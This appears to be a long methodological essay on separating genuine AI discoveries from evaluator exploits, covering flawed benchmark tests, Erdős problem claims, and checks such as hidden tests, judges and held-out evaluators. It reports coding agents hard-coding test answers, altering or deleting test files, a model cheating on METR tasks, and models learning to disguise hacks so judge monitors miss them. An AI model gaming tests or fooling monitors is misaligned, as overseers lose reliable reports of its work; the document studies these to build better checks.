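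Experts came to accept TD-Gammon's choice largely because of rollouts, in which a program plays a position to the end many times with different dice. If a game is worth plus or minus one point and two moves differ by 0.05 points on average, the earlier formula, 16σ²/d², gives 6,400 games for each move to tell them apart. No player could judge such a small difference from memory, so expert opinion was weak evidence against the new move.

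Rollouts can also be wrong, because a program plays both sides. If it plays badly after the traditional opening, the rollout will underrate that opening. Repeating the test with a different program would help rule this out.

AlphaGo's move 37 is more famous, but the usual evidence for it is weaker. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, that commentators first thought might be a mistake. AlphaGo's win in that game is only slight evidence that the move was brilliant, though many people took it as proof, because the move was one of about 200. Researchers could test the move more directly by having strong programs play many games from that position, with and without it.

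AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would play the move at about one in 10,000. This figure shows only that the move was unusual, though people sometimes repeat it as if it were the program's estimate of the move's quality.

Two games after move 37, Lee found an unexpected move, and AlphaGo replied with moves that again looked like mistakes. This time they were mistakes, and AlphaGo lost the game. Anyone who had learned from move 37 to trust the program's strange moves would have been wrong to trust these.

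### Evaluators that reject correct answers

Automatic evaluators can reject correct answers without anyone noticing. SWE-bench Verified measures how well AI models fix real problems in Python software by running tests on each fix. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, an earlier version often had tests specific enough to reject correct solutions. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500, but many flawed tests remained.

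In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Based on the audit's percentages, 49 had tests that were too narrow, 26 had tests that were too wide, and seven had other faults.

A narrow test accepts only one way of writing the solution. In one problem, the model must make a diagram tool recognise type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it uses. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the problem description. A model can fix the tool correctly and still fail because it chose a different name.

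A wide test checks for things that the problem description doesn't ask for. In another problem, a function that solves equations in modular arithmetic misses the solution x = 0. For example, x⁵ and 289 should leave the same remainder when divided by 17. Since 289 is 17 × 17, its remainder is 0, so x = 0 is a solution. The tests also check two other repairs that the problem doesn't describe, so a model can make the requested repair and still fail.

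The narrow and wide tests together affect 75 of the 138 problems, or 54%. OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so 54% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. But even if all the other problems were sound, 15% of the benchmark's 500 problems would have tests that can reject correct work.

Such tests can also favour models that have seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Because a test like this can reject an honest solution and accept a remembered one, loosening it may reduce both false alarms and misses.

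Errors in mathematics benchmarks are harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports "small but critical errors" in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult questions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) says the revision corrected 135 problems and removed 12, but doesn't say how many of the errors caused correct answers to fail.

Scores rose across the board after the revision, which suggests that many of the errors had held models back. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 went from about 35.4% to 72.5% on the hardest tier, and concludes that the old version had been marking its correct answers wrong. The arithmetic makes this doubtful as a full explanation:

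- Before the revision, 35.4% of the 48 private problems in that tier is 17 correct answers.
- The revision removed seven problems from the tier. If they were all private and the model had failed them all, its score would rise to 17 out of 41, or 41%.
- It also corrected 12 problems. If the model had failed all of these before and now solved every one, its score would reach 29 out of 41, or 71%.

So even if every benchmark change had helped the model as much as possible, its score would have been slightly below 72.5%. The two scores come from different sources, and differences in how they ran the model probably explain some of the gain. Correcting a problem also doesn't always mean that a right answer had been rejected, since the old question may have been impossible to answer as written.

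Scientific reference data can contain errors too. Sebastian Pios, a chemist at Zhejiang Lab in China, noticed that his AI model's predicted boiling points consistently disagreed with a standard database. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that he assumed the model was wrong until he read the original papers and found that the errors were in the database. Some of the errors came from measurements about a century old. Checking another database might not have helped, because it could have copied the same numbers.

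### What too much suspicion costs

The most obvious harm of a wrong rejection is the loss of a correct result. When OpenAI published its 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them "AI garbage". In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he says he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Deleting such emails is sensible for a busy mathematician, but an unreadable paper can still contain a correct theorem.

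A language model's judgment that a result is wrong isn't enough to reject it either, and is weak evidence unless the model can point to a step that fails. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports that when Melissa Lee of Monash University asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the most prominent claims, the model called it a serious hallucination.

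Suspicion can also keep people from looking in the right place. In 2026, an OpenAI model helped disprove a conjecture Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. Marcus, in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, reports an explanation from Thomas Bloom, who reviewed the model's output, that most mathematicians who had worked on the conjecture believed it was true and tried to prove it, while the model persisted with approaches that people might have dismissed. Bloom wrote this for an article that OpenAI released, but it is plausible, since people who expect a proof have less reason to search for a counterexample.

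Researchers can build the same bias into a search by penalising solutions that look odd. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. In the textbook design, each light sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, which steers the robot towards the light. Many of the evolved robots instead spun towards it in loops. A penalty for turning, which looks wasteful, could have removed the better solution. Lehman and colleagues report that spinning still worked at high motor speeds, where the textbook design failed, and that the spinning robots got stuck in corners less often and coped better with differences between individual robots.

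A hasty repair can also destroy evidence. If Krenn had made MELVIN reject anything above nine dimensions, its output would have looked more sensible, but he would have lost its most interesting result. Even when the bug is real, a hasty repair may remove the symptom and leave the cause. When the simulated robot arm's main motor was disabled, the search took five times as long as before. The researchers could have given it more time or made the task easier, but they watched the arm instead and found the bug.

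### Evidence for calling something an exploit

Before anyone edits the evaluator, the researcher should save the solution, its random seed and inputs, and an exact copy of the evaluator. Saving these takes almost no effort, whereas finding the solution again may take a lot of computation. In 50,000 processor-hours, MELVIN found only one solution that broke the limit, and another run might not have found it.

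The next step is to explain the result, which is easier if the solution is simple. Krenn and colleagues later developed THESEUS, a program that represents each experiment as a network and deletes connections until removing any more would ruin the result. According to Scientific American, the team needed days or weeks to understand MELVIN's designs but can usually understand those from THESEUS almost immediately.

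Searching for a general method can also make a solution easier to understand. The University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics* describes a language model that writes short Python programs, each of which designs a whole family of experiments. People can read the program to find the idea behind the designs, then run it to design larger experiments and check those separately. If the larger designs work too, the original result is unlikely to be a numerical accident.

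Exhaustive testing can replace some of this work when the number of cases is small, as with Hodjat's rule set. For a benchmark with thousands of answers, researchers can read a random sample of the rejected ones. If none of 20 is correct, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 14% of all rejections are mistakes, because 0.86^20 is about 0.05. They can also ask an engineer to solve a few tasks using only the descriptions. The tests need fixing if they reject a correct solution.

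Anyone who calls a result an exploit should be able to name the flaw it uses and show that the score falls when only that flaw is fixed. If nobody can show this, "unexplained" is a more accurate label than "exploit", and the solution is worth keeping.

How much evidence to require depends on the cost of each mistake. If p is the chance that a result is an exploit, discarding it makes sense only when

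p × cost of keeping an exploit > (1 − p) × cost of losing a discovery

Suppose losing a discovery is ten times as bad as keeping an exploit on file for further study. Then deleting a solution is justified only if p, the probability that it is an exploit, exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. In the earlier example, failing one perturbation test raised that probability from 50% to 89%. Deleting the solution isn't justified because 89% is below the threshold, though it is far too high to announce a discovery.

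## How often surprises fall each way and how often the checks err

Many of the probabilities so far have rested on invented numbers, such as even odds that a high score comes from an exploit or a breakthrough. To replace them with real ones, researchers need to measure how often surprising results turn out to be exploits and how often each check is wrong. Both rates require a count of everything the researchers tried, not just the cases they remember, and few studies have that count.

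### Thirty-two stories out of ninety

The 2018 collection of anecdotes can't supply a base rate because its organisers printed only 32 of the 90 submissions they received. Suppose that half of the printed stories, 16, were exploits. Exploits would make up 18% of all submissions if the 58 unprinted ones were all discoveries, and 82% if they were all exploits.

The 90 submissions were a selected sample, because somebody had to see the call, remember a surprise and think it made a good story. Exploits were probably overrepresented, because a genuine discovery can become an ordinary paper, whereas Lehman and colleagues write that researchers often see an exploit as a frustrating distraction. Nobody counted the searches that ended without a surprise, so the collection can't show how often a search produces an exploit.

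### Seven hundred open problems

The best count of surprising claims comes from mathematics. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open in Thomas Bloom's database of Erdős problems. An AI verifier screened Aletheia's answers, and human experts graded those that passed.

| Stage | Number |
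|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 |
| Candidate solutions after the AI screening | 212 |
| Candidates that the experts graded | 200 |
| Wrong | 137 |
| Valid, but for a misread question | 50 |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 |

Of the graded candidates, 68.5% were mistakes and 6.5% were what the researchers wanted. The other 50 are the closest thing to exploits. Their arguments are valid, so a verifier that checks only the logic would accept them, but they answer a misreading of the question. Among the 63 valid arguments, they outnumber the correct answers by almost four to one. A formal proof in Lean wouldn't have helped if its statement contained the same misreading.

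Of the 13 correct answers, the paper's abstract counts five as seemingly new and eight as already in the literature, while the body of the same version, dated 5 February 2026, counts four and nine. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, repeats the abstract's figures, while *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives four new solutions. The February revision had moved one problem, number 935, from the new solutions to the rediscoveries. New and correct solutions make up 2% or 2.5% of the graded candidates, depending on the count.

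Even the four aren't clean successes, because each came with something that the researchers had to correct or leave out:

- For problem 652, the agent cited a theorem that the researchers couldn't find. A similar theorem exists with different exponents, and the argument works once those replace the agent's.
- For problem 1051, the proof contained a minor error about strict inequalities. Someone has since formalised the solution in Lean.
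- Problem 1040 asks two questions. The agent answered the first correctly and the second incorrectly.
- For problem 654, the agent solved the version in the database but got a harder, older version wrong.

Feng and colleagues passed all four answers because each had a sound central idea, but a grader who required a flawless answer would have failed them all.

Problem 654 also shows how hard it can be to tell a solution from a misreading. It asks whether, among n points in the plane with no four on a circle, some point must have nearly n different distances to the others. The agent put half the points on a vertical line and half on a horizontal one, in mirror-image pairs around the crossing. From any point on the vertical line, the two members of a horizontal pair are equally far away, so those n/2 points give only n/4 distances. The other points on the vertical line add at most n/2 − 1, for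 a total below 3n/4, so the answer is no. But Erdős had elsewhere also required that no three points lie on a line, which rules out this construction. Feng and colleagues count the result as solving only part of the problem, which seems fair.

### What the denominator means

Jiang and colleagues object to reporting 13 out of 700 as a 1.9% success rate, because the 13 mix solving problems with finding old solutions, and nobody had separately established that all 700 problems were open. On 31 October 2025, the database listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that "open" here roughly means that a mathematician had searched online for a solution and found none. Feng and colleagues themselves suggest that the problems they resolved were open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

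The study also can't show how many correct answers the AI verifier rejected, because the experts graded only the answers it passed.

Aletheia did much better on First Proof, a set of ten lemmas that eleven mathematicians released from their current research in February 2026. According to Liu, a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's solutions, and experts judged about five solutions from an internal OpenAI model correct. Ten problems are too few to give a precise rate, and six out of ten is statistically compatible with a rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. But the contrast with 1.9% shows how much a success rate depends on who picked the problems and why.

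### Registers and collections

A community wiki records many more results but has no denominator at all. It lists AI activity on Erdős problems, and Jiang and colleagues counted its entries, which run to 30 June 2026:

| Category on the wiki | Problems |
|---|---|
| AI alone, no comparable earlier work found | 57 |
| AI alone, comparable work found afterwards | 24 |
| AI alone, building on known work | 37 |
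| Significant human collaboration | 116 |
| Search for earlier literature | 77 |
| Formalising a proof or result | 184 |

Two smaller categories cover rewriting and computation. The table can't be added up to get the number of solved problems or a success rate, because one problem can appear in several categories, contributors chose what to list, and the entries include partial, incorrect and unverified results. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), another survey of AI claims about open problems, also does not treat its own table as a definitive count of solved problems.

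The wiki allows a rough estimate of how often an apparently new result turns out to have a precedent. The first two categories contain 61 and 25 entries (a few problems have more than one). In both, the people involved knew of no comparable work beforehand, but they later found some for the 25 entries in the second category, or 29% of the 86. Further searching will probably move more entries from the first category to the second, so 29% is more likely to be too low than too high.

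It would be a similar mistake to treat 9% as the success rate for OpenAI's October 2026 collection, which has 372 families of results from about 4,000 problems. OpenAI selected and combined the outputs, and one family can contain several theorems, consequences and alternative proofs.

The collection's error rate is just as hard to interpret. Besides the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew, Liu reports that it revised 14 within days, for a total of about 2.4% of the 722. The three withdrawals all came from one sign error in a shared construction, so they could be counted as a single mistake. But about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release, and corrections appear only where somebody has looked. Liu also reports that OSVerify, a proof-checking agent he helped to build, found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. The 11 theorems may still be true, since a proof can survive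 a small error, as Aletheia's did.

A list fixed in advance avoids some of these problems. FrontierMath Erdős, for example, gives every model the same 68 conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom list solutions found outside the benchmark's protocol separately and give no model credit for them. Once a solution is public, later models may have seen it in training, so Epoch AI proposes comparing models only on problems still unsolved at their training cutoffs. Epoch AI acknowledges that the 68 problems are still a poor sample of mathematics as a whole.

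### How often coding agents cheat

The rate of exploits by AI systems depends heavily on the tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems. Each agent worked in a folder that held the problem, a template for the solution, the test cases and the script that ran them, so it could copy the expected answers into its program or edit the tests.

Nine of the problems had faulty tests. Some tests accepted only one of several valid outputs, and others contained cases that broke the problem's own rules. Gabor and colleagues report these nine problems separately. The table shows how often each agent hard-coded test answers or altered the tests, but not how often it simply deleted the test file.

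| Agent | 145 sound problems | 9 faulty problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 0.7% | 44% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 2.1% | 33% |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.7% | 22% |

The last column is based on four, three and two problems for the three agents, so their ranking means little. The difference between the columns is more convincing because it is large for all three agents. When an honest program can't pass, cheating is the only way to get the score, so an exploit rate partly measures the evaluator.

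The measured rate also depends on how reward hacking is defined. Gabor and colleagues classify heuristic solutions as misaligned behavior but not as reward hacking, and Claude Code also gave these on 20.7% of the sound problems. One kind solves small inputs properly and returns 0 for large ones because 0 is usually right. Counting heuristic solutions as reward hacking would raise Claude Code's rate from 2.1% to 22.8%. A heuristic may be an honest attempt at a problem the agent couldn't solve, so 2.1% seems the better estimate of deliberate cheating, and 22.8% the better estimate of how often the result can't be trusted.

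These were models from 2025. The researchers also tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, using simpler agent software, and found no significant overall trend over time. The rate fell among Anthropic's reasoning models as they became more capable. Gabor and colleagues warn that the cheating may simply have moved to harder tasks than those in their fixed set.

Rates from the studies described earlier are even further apart. Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5% of an agent's GPU kernels, Zhong and colleagues' attackers beat 16% of tasks when told to cheat, and 73.8% of the kernel results in the Weco AI paper were classified as reward hacking. These figures measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless.

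### One model and three time horizons

How researchers treat suspected exploits can change a headline result more than any improvement in the model. METR measures AI systems by their 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time. METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

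Its usual rule is to count a run with cheating as a failure. R&D World gives the results under that rule and two alternatives:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours |

A made-up example shows how the same runs can give such different answers. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the researcher drops the runs with cheating (three out of six), and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so it is below 16 hours under the first rule, at 16 hours under the second and above 16 hours under the third.

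Each rule assumes something about what the model would have done without the exploit. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would never have found an honest solution, which is probably too harsh. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs assumes that they would have gone like the others. If a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs are the ones it found easier, and its horizon is overestimated.

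Discarding suspect runs also leaves little data. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, and that dropping the suspect runs removed data from some of the most informative tasks. The 71-hour estimate has a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The estimate above 270 hours is far outside the range the tasks can measure reliably. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. The 11.3-hour estimate is the most useful for comparing models, since METR normally applies the same rule, but it reflects how often the model solved tasks honestly more than what it could do.

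### How often the checks err

*EvilGenie* is also one of the few studies to test several checks on the same solutions. The researchers hid 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and flagged any program that passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. They also flagged edits to the test files and asked language models to judge the final code.

The following counts are estimates from the paper's percentages for the sound problems. Across the three agents, eight programs passed the visible tests without solving the problem in general. The hidden tests caught five and missed the other three, which used a heuristic. The hidden tests came from the same pool as the visible ones, so a wrong method that works on nearly everything in the pool tends to pass both. Among 262 legitimate programs that passed the visible tests, the hidden tests wrongly flagged four, or 1.5%. Each failed only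 one hidden test, typically because of an edge case or slow code, so a rule that required two failures would have cleared them all.

Checking for edited files did worse at identifying bad solutions. It flagged only Gemini, which sometimes deleted the test script after passing, apparently to tidy up. Gemini's program was correct every time, but in one case it had altered the script, which Gabor and colleagues still count as reward hacking. The check is better at revealing what an agent did than whether its solution works, and it can't detect answers copied into the program.

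The language-model judges seem the most accurate of the three. Gabor and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human review of the 308 programs from Codex and Claude Code. On the sound problems, GPT-5 missed no reward hacks and raised one false alarm. On the faulty ones, it missed two and raised two false alarms, although the researchers say most of these could reasonably be judged either way. An older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, missed four hacks on the sound problems.

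The estimated miss rate rests on very few cases. The paper counts 12 reward hacks among the 308 programs, but its tables add up to 11, of which only four were on sound problems. The judge caught all four, but a judge that misses half of all hacks would do the same one time in 16. At the usual 95% level, the data rule out only miss rates above about 53%. The false-alarm rate, one in 286, is much better established.

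The study may also have undercounted misses. Human reviewers looked at programs that at least one check had flagged, 27 problems in all, and only spot-checked the rest. An exploit that every judge overlooked could therefore be counted as a legitimate program, and each judge's pass scored as correct.

A study can avoid this by planting flaws, so the researchers know the right answer from the start. Luo and colleagues planted some of the flaws in their study, and their judge did much worse, catching 78% of flaws and wrongly flagging 30% of sound projects. Finding a subtle flaw in a whole research project is harder than noticing test answers in a short program, so neither pair of figures is likely to carry over to other work.

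A check meant to miss as little as possible will usually flag a great deal. Jiang and colleagues describe an audit of five collections of formal mathematics problems that raised 4,833 flags. Software confirmed 398 of them (8%) as real faults, such as false statements and theorems with no content. The other flags aren't all false alarms, because software can't prove every real fault.

### What a pass is worth

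Suppose a check catches 90% of exploits and wrongly rejects 10% of discoveries. How much to trust a result that passes depends on how common exploits are among the results being checked. If 700 of 1,000 surprising results are exploits, 70 exploits pass, along with 270 of the 300 discoveries, so exploits make up 21% of the 340 results that pass. If 950 of the 1,000 are exploits, 95 exploits and 45 discoveries pass, so exploits make up 68% of the 140 results that pass.

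| Exploits among all surprises | Exploits among results that pass | Discoveries among results that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 50% |
| 70% | 21% | 5% |
| 95% | 68% | 0.6% |

How researchers should use the same check therefore depends on how common exploits are in their field. Where exploits are rare, a result that passes is almost certainly genuine, but half of the rejected results are genuine too, so researchers should review the rejects. Where exploits are common, most results that pass are still exploits, and the rejects are rarely worth reviewing.

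Which kind of error a researcher reduces also matters. In the 95% case, eliminating false alarms would lower the share of exploits among the results that pass only from 68% to 66%. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% would lower it to 17%.

In the Erdős study, 187 of the 200 candidates that reached the experts (93.5%) were wrong or beside the point. If those experts had the 10% error rates described above, they would have accepted about 19 of the 187 bad candidates and 12 of the 13 good ones, so most of the announced solutions would have been bad.

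A research team can estimate its own base rate from the share of results that its check flags. If f is that share, c the catch rate and a the false-alarm rate, then

share of exploits = (f − a) / (c − a)

If a check flags 90% of exploits (c = 0.9) and 10% of genuine discoveries (a = 0.1), a team that flags 33 of 50 surprising results (66%) can estimate that 70% are exploits. With only 50 results, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 86%, and the share of exploits among results that pass the check could be anywhere from 12% to 41%.

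A team can measure the formula's c and a by mixing in solutions whose status it already knows. With about 100 known exploits, it can measure a 90% catch rate to within six percentage points. The measured rate will be too high if the known exploits are easier to catch than the ones an optimizer finds, which is likely when the same team built the check and wrote the exploits.

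## Combining the checks into one procedure

When exploits are common, many get past a single check. A second check can remove most of the rest, but only if it catches exploits the first one misses. It therefore helps to know which causes of a false high score each check can expose.

### What each check can expose

The entries below are judgments based on the cases in earlier sections, since nobody has measured most of these rates.

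| Check | Luck | Memorised test inputs | Grader bug | Simulator error | Leaked or known answer | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Seconds |
| Null solutions | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Minutes |
| Fresh samples | Usually | Usually | No | No | Sometimes | One run per sample |
| Perturbation test | Sometimes | Usually | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Minutes to hours |
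| Reading and ablation | No | Usually | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Hours to days |
| Literature and specialists | No | No | No | No | Usually | Hours to weeks |
| Independent evaluator | Usually | Sometimes | Usually | Sometimes | No | Days to write, minutes to run |
| Physical build or original hardware | Sometimes | Sometimes | Usually | Usually | No | Minutes to months |

An audit at IBM shows why one check isn't enough. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, examined programs that language models had evolved for five tasks. On one task, scheduling 300 transactions, the best evolved program scored 5.06 times as high as the best program from independent sampling, where a model writes each program from scratch. But the evolved program had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. When the researchers required every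 program to schedule all of them, the ratio fell to 1.02.

On another task, programs planned data transfers across a network, and the simulator calculated the cost from network data that each program supplied. Rerunning an exploit gave the same false cost. The researchers caught it only by comparing the supplied network with the real one.

The table leaves out badly specified goals, such as the one that rewarded Sims's falling creatures, because a person has to judge whether a correct score reflects what the task-setter wanted.

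### What a second check adds

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 surprising results are exploits, and that researchers run two checks with the error rates above and accept only results that pass both. The first check passes 70 exploits and 270 discoveries. If the two checks' errors are independent, the second passes 7 of those exploits and 243 of the discoveries. The researchers therefore accept 250 results, of which 2.8% are exploits, and reject the other 57 discoveries.

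The second check helps much less if it misses the same exploits as the first. This can happen even if the checks are written separately, because separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. The table assumes that the two checks' false alarms are independent even when their misses are not.

| Checks | Exploits accepted | Discoveries accepted | Exploits among accepted results |
|---|---|---|---|
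| One | 70 | 270 | 21% |
| Two, independent | 7 | 243 | 2.8% |
| Two, sharing half their blind spots | about 39 | 243 | 14% |
| Two, sharing all their blind spots | 70 | 243 | 22% |

In the last row, the second check removes no more exploits but rejects 27 more discoveries, so the researchers would have done better with one check.

Researchers can recover many of the lost discoveries by running both checks on every result and reviewing those on which the checks disagree. If the checks are independent, 570 results fail both, and only 3 of those are discoveries. Another 180 pass only one check, and a person who reviews them could recover up to 54 of the 57 lost discoveries. This requires running the second check on all 1,000 results instead of the 340 that passed the first, so it makes sense only when the second check takes few resources.

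### Which check to run first

When a failed check ends the investigation, the best order depends on what each check costs and how often it rejects a result. Suppose check A costs k_A and rejects a share q_A of results, and check B costs k_B and rejects q_B, independently of A. The average cost is

- k_A + (1 − q_A) × k_B if A goes first
- k_B + (1 − q_B) × k_A if B goes first

Running check A before check B takes less time on average when k_A / q_A is less than k_B / q_B, where k is the time a check takes and q is the fraction of results it rejects. For example, if A takes 10 minutes and rejects 30% of results, while B takes two hours and rejects 60%, starting with A takes 94 minutes on average and starting with B takes 124. A goes first even though it rejects fewer results, because it is so much faster.

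For most results, this suggests the following order, after saving the solution and the evaluator:

1. Compare the score with any hard limit.
2. Submit null solutions to the evaluator.
3. Score the winner and a baseline on fresh samples.
4. Change the evaluation and score both again.
5. Read the solution and disable the parts that look suspicious.
6. Search the literature and ask specialists, if the claim is that the result is new.
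7. Score the solution on an independent evaluator.
8. Build it or run it on the original hardware.

The order should change with the task. For a claimed new material, step 6 may need to come first, because an hour of searching the literature can make weeks of experiments unnecessary. If an independent evaluator already exists, running it may take less time than reading the code.

Researchers can also save time by checking only results that would change the conclusion. Oved and colleagues audited searches that had each produced 200 programs. They went through the programs in order and re-ran one only if its score would beat the best valid score so far, which took about six re-runs per search.

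### When to stop

Let p be the chance that a result is an exploit after the checks so far. Another check costs k, catches a share c of exploits and rejects a share a of discoveries. If the researcher would otherwise accept the result, the check is justified when

p × c × cost of a miss − (1 − p) × a × cost of a false alarm > k

In the example, a result that has passed one check has a 21% chance of being an exploit. If either kind of mistake wastes 100 hours of work, the left side comes to about 10.6 hours. Timing a kernel again takes minutes, so the researcher should do it.

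Kriegman's frog-cell machines took days to build, but a batch of several designs with controls could easily take three weeks, or 120 working hours. By this rule, the build is justified only if each mistake would waste more than about 1,130 hours. The team may build the organism anyway because they wanted a working one, but they should run every useful software check first.

Even a check that takes no resources to run can do harm by rejecting genuine discoveries. After two independent checks, the 250 accepted results contain 7 exploits. A third check would catch about 6 of them and reject about 24 of the 243 discoveries, so it is worth adding only if accepting an exploit is at least four times as bad as rejecting a discovery. If researchers instead look more closely at results that fail the third check, a wrongly flagged discovery only takes up the time spent looking.

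### When the search learns from the check

These calculations assume that the checks run after the search. If a check removes candidates during the search, its error rates change. Suppose it catches nine exploits in ten. The tenth survives and is copied, and the copies probably get past the check in the same way. After a few generations, most of the exploits in the population may be ones the check can't catch. The optimizer is now searching for solutions that both score well and pass the check.

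In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model to write code. The model could pass by overwriting the function that ran the tests, and a larger model judged its answers so that the researchers could penalise suspected hacks. In three training runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% as the hacks became more persuasive. For example, 29% of the hacks came with an explanation after the code, compared with 5% in training without a judge.

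Three other judges that were not used in training also lost 30% to 34% of their accuracy. Leaving a check out of the search therefore offers little protection if it shares the weaknesses of a check used in the search.

Wong and colleagues also simulated checks that made mistakes at random. Simulated checks with 70% or 90% accuracy worked as well as or better than real checks that had been at least as accurate before training. The model couldn't learn to exploit the random mistakes because they followed no pattern. The study used one small model, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to other models.

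The same thing can happen in an evolutionary search. *AI Finds A Way* describes a search for prompts that would get unsafe answers from a language model. Some of the prompts also caused the model that scored the answers to label safe ones as unsafe. The researchers replaced that model with a judge that compared answers, which was harder to fool.

### Keeping one check until the end

Researchers should keep at least one check out of the search and use it only on the finished solution. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents that improve a harness, the software that gives a language model its instructions and tools. An agent can test its changes on 160 visible tasks. When it finishes, the researchers freeze the harness and score it on 448 other tasks, whose results the agent never sees.

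*Harmony Harness* (2026) shows how misleading the visible score can be. One search revised a harness for writing secure code, keeping changes based on their raw results on 30 tasks. The harness's score on those tasks rose from 46.7 to a perfect score, but none of the gain in security carried over to other tasks. The paper therefore bases its claim for its own method on two scores held out from its search, 86.7 and 66.7.

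The best check to hold back is the one least like those used during the search, such as a physical build or tests written by another team. Like held-out data, it loses its value if researchers keep adjusting the solution and retesting it.

Using no checks during the search would also be a mistake, because exploits can crowd out everything else. In the worst transaction-scheduling search that Oved and colleagues audited, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit.

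### Vesper: barring exploits from reproducing

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes a check built into Vesper, a harness for evolving programs. After the evaluator scores a program, a second AI agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Flagged programs can't become parents, so they can't pass the exploit on.

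The researchers tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a square, with two runs per setting and the same token budget for each. When GPT-5.2-Codex wrote the programs, the reviewer flagged 7.8% of them, or 16.6% if the agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts. It flagged none when the cheaper GPT-5.1-Codex-mini wrote them.

Without the reviewer, GPT-5.2-Codex's highest score was over 10 billion. A simple limit rules this out. The circles' total area can't exceed 1, and for a given total area the radii add up to the most when all the circles are equal, so

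sum of radii ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88

Ishibashi and colleagues discarded scores above 3 afterwards. Without the reviewer, the best remaining score was 2.63599, whether or not the search used the database. With the reviewer, the best scores were 2.63110 with the database and 2.63599 without it. They say that detection improved the results for this model, but their table shows no gain in the best valid score. The searches with a reviewer also tested about a quarter fewer programs, because reviewing used part of the token budget.

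Two runs are too few to show that the reviewer is useless. The cutoff at 3 worked because these exploits had absurd scores, and it would have missed an exploit that scored 2.64. A reviewer may help more on tasks with no known limit. But nobody checked whether the flags were right, so the study can't show how many exploits the reviewer caught or how many sound programs it rejected.

### Beam: grading in a separate environment

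Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes checks at two stages of training a large language model by reinforcement learning.

The first stage tests the tasks before the model sees them. For tasks that involve typing commands into a computer, a script that does nothing must score 0 five times in a row, and a reference solution must score 1 five times in a row. An AI agent then tries to pass each task without doing the work properly, and the company discards any task where the agent succeeds.

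The second stage protects training from exploits. On software tasks, the company runs the tests on the model's code in a separate environment, so the model can't affect the tests by changing its own workspace. The company also removes later versions of the software that could reveal the answer. If the code passes, a judge model looks for signs of an exploit, and a successful exploit earns no reward.

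The separate environment is probably a more durable protection than the judge, because it blocks a whole class of exploits without having to recognise them. The model can learn to disguise an exploit so that the judge misses it.

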